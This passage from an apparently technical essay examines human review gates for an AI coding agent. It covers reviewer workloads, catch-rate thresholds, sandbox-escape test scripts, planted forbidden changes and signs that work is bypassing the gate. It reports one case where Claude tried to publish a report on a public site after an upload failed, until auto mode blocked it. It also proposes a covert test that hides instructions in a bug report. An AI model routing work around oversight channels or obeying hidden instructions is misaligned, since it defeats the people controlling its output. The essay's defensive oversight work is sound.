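At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median AI-authored pull request after the mandate changed 66 lines. At an assumed pace of 300 lines an hour, reading one takes 13 minutes, and two more minutes for the comment and other items makes 15. Assume also that a command takes 30 seconds to judge, that any other crossing takes a minute, and that the developer has one hour a day for all of this:

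| What the developer reviews | Decisions a day | Minutes required | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 400 | 200 | 9 seconds |
| Every boundary crossing, including four pull requests | 30 | 78 | 2 minutes |
| Bundles | 4 | 60 | 15 minutes |

Reviewing every command would take more than three hours, and the developer would still have to read the finished code. Bundling saves only 18 minutes compared with reviewing each crossing, but it reduces the interruptions from 30 to four. Bundling works only if the rules and the model can settle nearly all the other crossings.

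Fifteen minutes is not much time. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, where each task involved a single function, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of the difference may be the time it took to fix the defect.

This schedule also has no slack. Half of all pull requests are longer than the median, and one with 300 changed lines would take the whole hour. With a second agent, the developer would have seven and a half minutes per bundle, about half the time needed. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. Above that limit, the company has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Here the limit could be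 four bundles a day, with the fifth waiting until the next morning.

### When the gate beats a command reviewer

Let s be the share of all harm that leaves through gated channels, and c the fraction of that harm that reviewers catch. The gate then stops s × c of all harm. If a person approving commands would catch a fraction h of all harm, the gate does better when

s × c > h, or c > h / s.

With the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught and an s of 0.8, c has to exceed 0.136 / 0.8 = 17%. This calculation assumes that all harm is equally serious and that the testers' result would hold for every kind of harm.

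Deleting the machine also helps. If it undoes a fraction d of the harm that stays inside, the design stops or undoes s × c + (1 − s) × d of all harm. With d at 0.5, c has to exceed only 4.5%. But someone who approves commands could use a disposable machine as well, and then the fair comparison is

c > h × (1 − (1 − s) × d) / s,

which gives 15.3%. So most of the benefit of a disposable machine is available with either kind of check.

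The threshold depends heavily on what the gate replaces. Without counting the disposable machine, c would have to exceed these values:

| Alternative to the gate | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (h = 5%) | 10% | 6% | 5% |
| Testers overall (h = 13.6%) | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| Anthropic's classifier (h = 89%) | Impossible | Impossible | 94% |

If s is 0.8, even a perfect reviewer at the gate stops only 80% of all harm, less than the classifier's 89%, so this design also keeps a model reviewing the commands. But on Ji and colleagues' ambiguous tasks, auto mode stopped only 19% of the actions it should have, and the gate would match that with a c of 24%. If a classifier that catches 89% and a gate with a c of 50% made independent mistakes, together they would stop about 93% of all harm. In practice they would probably stop less, because harm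 that looks routine can get past both.

The value of s depends mostly on where the company draws the edge. Zhong and colleagues classified cases of confirmed harm and demonstrated attacks, and found that 17% were secret leaks and the rest involved overwritten or deleted files. If an agent worked directly on a developer's laptop with a gate only on the network, s would be around 0.17 and c would have to exceed 80%. When the agent works on a clone, s is much higher because a damaged project file does lasting harm only if it passes the gate.

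Nobody has measured c. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%, which would be well above 17%. But two thirds of their tasks contained a defect of some kind, while a real reviewer might go for months without seeing a harmful change. The rate also ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These groups are small, but the difference suggests that people stay alert only briefly after a visible failure.

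Two papers give reason to expect a low c. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that reviewing outputs alone doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. A better display may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

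### Trying every channel from inside

A company can test the fixed limits without involving reviewers. A tester runs a script inside the machine, with exactly the agent's permissions, that tries every row of the inventory. For this agent, the script would try to:

- push to the main branch and to another repository
- look up and contact an address that isn't on the allowlist
- upload a file to the internal copy of the package registry
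- post a fourth status update, and one on somebody else's issue
- leave a Git hook in the clone, to find out whether it reaches a developer's machine
- keep using the network after the tester has stopped the proxy

Each attempt should carry a made-up string that the tester can search for at the destination, for example in the log of a server the company controls. An error inside the machine doesn't prove that nothing left, because the request may have gone out and only the reply failed to come back. The script should also check that ordinary builds and downloads still work, since people turn off sandboxes that get in their way. The tester should rerun the script whenever someone changes the machine, the harness or the network rules.

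The last column of the inventory needs a test too. Every few months, a developer could revert a merged test change, replace a dummy credential, and restore the repository and the memory file from backups. A colleague could then compare the results with the originals and note how long each step took. The test is best run while the person who set up the backups is away, because a real incident may happen during such an absence.

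### Planting forbidden changes

To measure c, the company can plant harmless but forbidden changes among the real ones. A plant could be a password that works nowhere, a deleted test unrelated to the bug, or a comment mentioning an invented customer. The releasing program has to remove the plant before anything goes out, whatever the reviewer decides. It then notifies the reviewer that there was a plant.

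Reid and colleagues recommend such tests and also suggest replaying past near misses. The right answer to an old case may not be obvious, so they propose that people first judge it with plenty of time. The company can then compare that judgment with what reviewers catch under their normal load.

If reviewers catch all of 60 plants, their true miss rate could still be almost 5%. Reviewers with a 5% miss rate would catch all 60 with probability 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%, which is just low enough to rule out that rate by the usual 95% standard. In general, no misses in n cases leaves an upper limit of about 3/n on the miss rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, reviewers would have to catch all of about 300 plants.

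At four bundles a day, with a plant in every tenth bundle, 60 plants take 150 working days. The company can find out much sooner whether c exceeds 17%. If the developer catches 10 of the first 20 plants, which take 50 working days, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from about 27% to 73%, entirely above 17%.

### False threats at airports

Airports have long used a similar method. The X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. After the screener responds, the machine shows whether the threat was false. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these images from four years at a European airport, where they appeared in 2.9% of bags.

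Screeners who caught more of the false threats also did better in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. So scores on planted cases are some guide to how well reviewers catch real ones. But the screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the false threats. Some stored images look artificial, and screeners may come to recognise those they have seen before. The researchers advise replacing easy images once the average score approaches 90%. A company should likewise keep writing new plants, and treat its score on them as an optimistic estimate of c.

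Buser and colleagues found that telling good screeners from poor ones with minimal reliability took about 100 false threats per screener, and that decisions affecting someone's job required about twice as many. With one plant in every ten bundles, a developer who reviews four bundles a day would need a year to see 100 plants. The company should therefore use the results to judge the gate, not to rank its reviewers.

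The researchers also advise against dropping covert tests, because screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the machine tells them it contains no false threat. For the bug-fixing agent, a covert test could be a bug report with hidden instructions to add a harmless but forbidden line. This would test the agent, the model that checks its code, and the developer.

Planted cases can also make people more alert, but perhaps only to what the plants contain. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters on a screen and added trials that always contained a target. In one experiment with 32 students, the share of rare targets they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another, students looked for two letters, and those whose extra trials contained only one of the letters got no better at finding the other.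 A company that plants only passwords may therefore make its reviewers better at finding passwords without making them better at noticing a deleted test.

In both experiments, a quarter of the trials were extra, so one plant in ten bundles may be enough to measure attention but too few to improve it. Reviewing the four bundles at different times of day, instead of in one sitting, might help more. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high.

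### Signs of a failing gate

Near-total approval is a reason to look at the results on planted changes. If reviewers approve those as well, the gate is failing.

Another sign is a review too short for the reviewer to have read the diff. The company should measure how long the diff is open, not how much the reviewer clicks or types. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent 62% of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect, and 43% on tasks where they missed it. A long review is weak evidence of careful reading, since the reviewer may have been away from the screen.

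A colleague can check the longer reviews by picking an approved change and asking the reviewer to explain it without help from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a stricter version for AI companies, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work. If those people can't explain it, they have to stop developing it until they can.

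Exceptions tend to accumulate. In mid-2026, the share of Claude Code users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands grew by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date. The company should also count overrides, in which a person releases something that a rule or model refused. If the number rises, the rule may be too strict, or people may have stopped taking refusals seriously. Reading a sample of overrides should show which.

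The hardest sign to notice is work that moves to an unguarded channel. Either the agent or a developer can move it. In one case at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked the attempt. A developer in a hurry might copy the agent's fix to their own laptop and push it under their own name.

The gate doesn't record anything that bypasses it, so the company has to compare the gate's records with those of the systems on the other side. If the repository contains 50 changes from the agent in a month and the gate released 40, the other ten bypassed it. This count misses changes made under a developer's name, but those may show up as a drop in the number of bundles while the team keeps closing bugs at the same rate.
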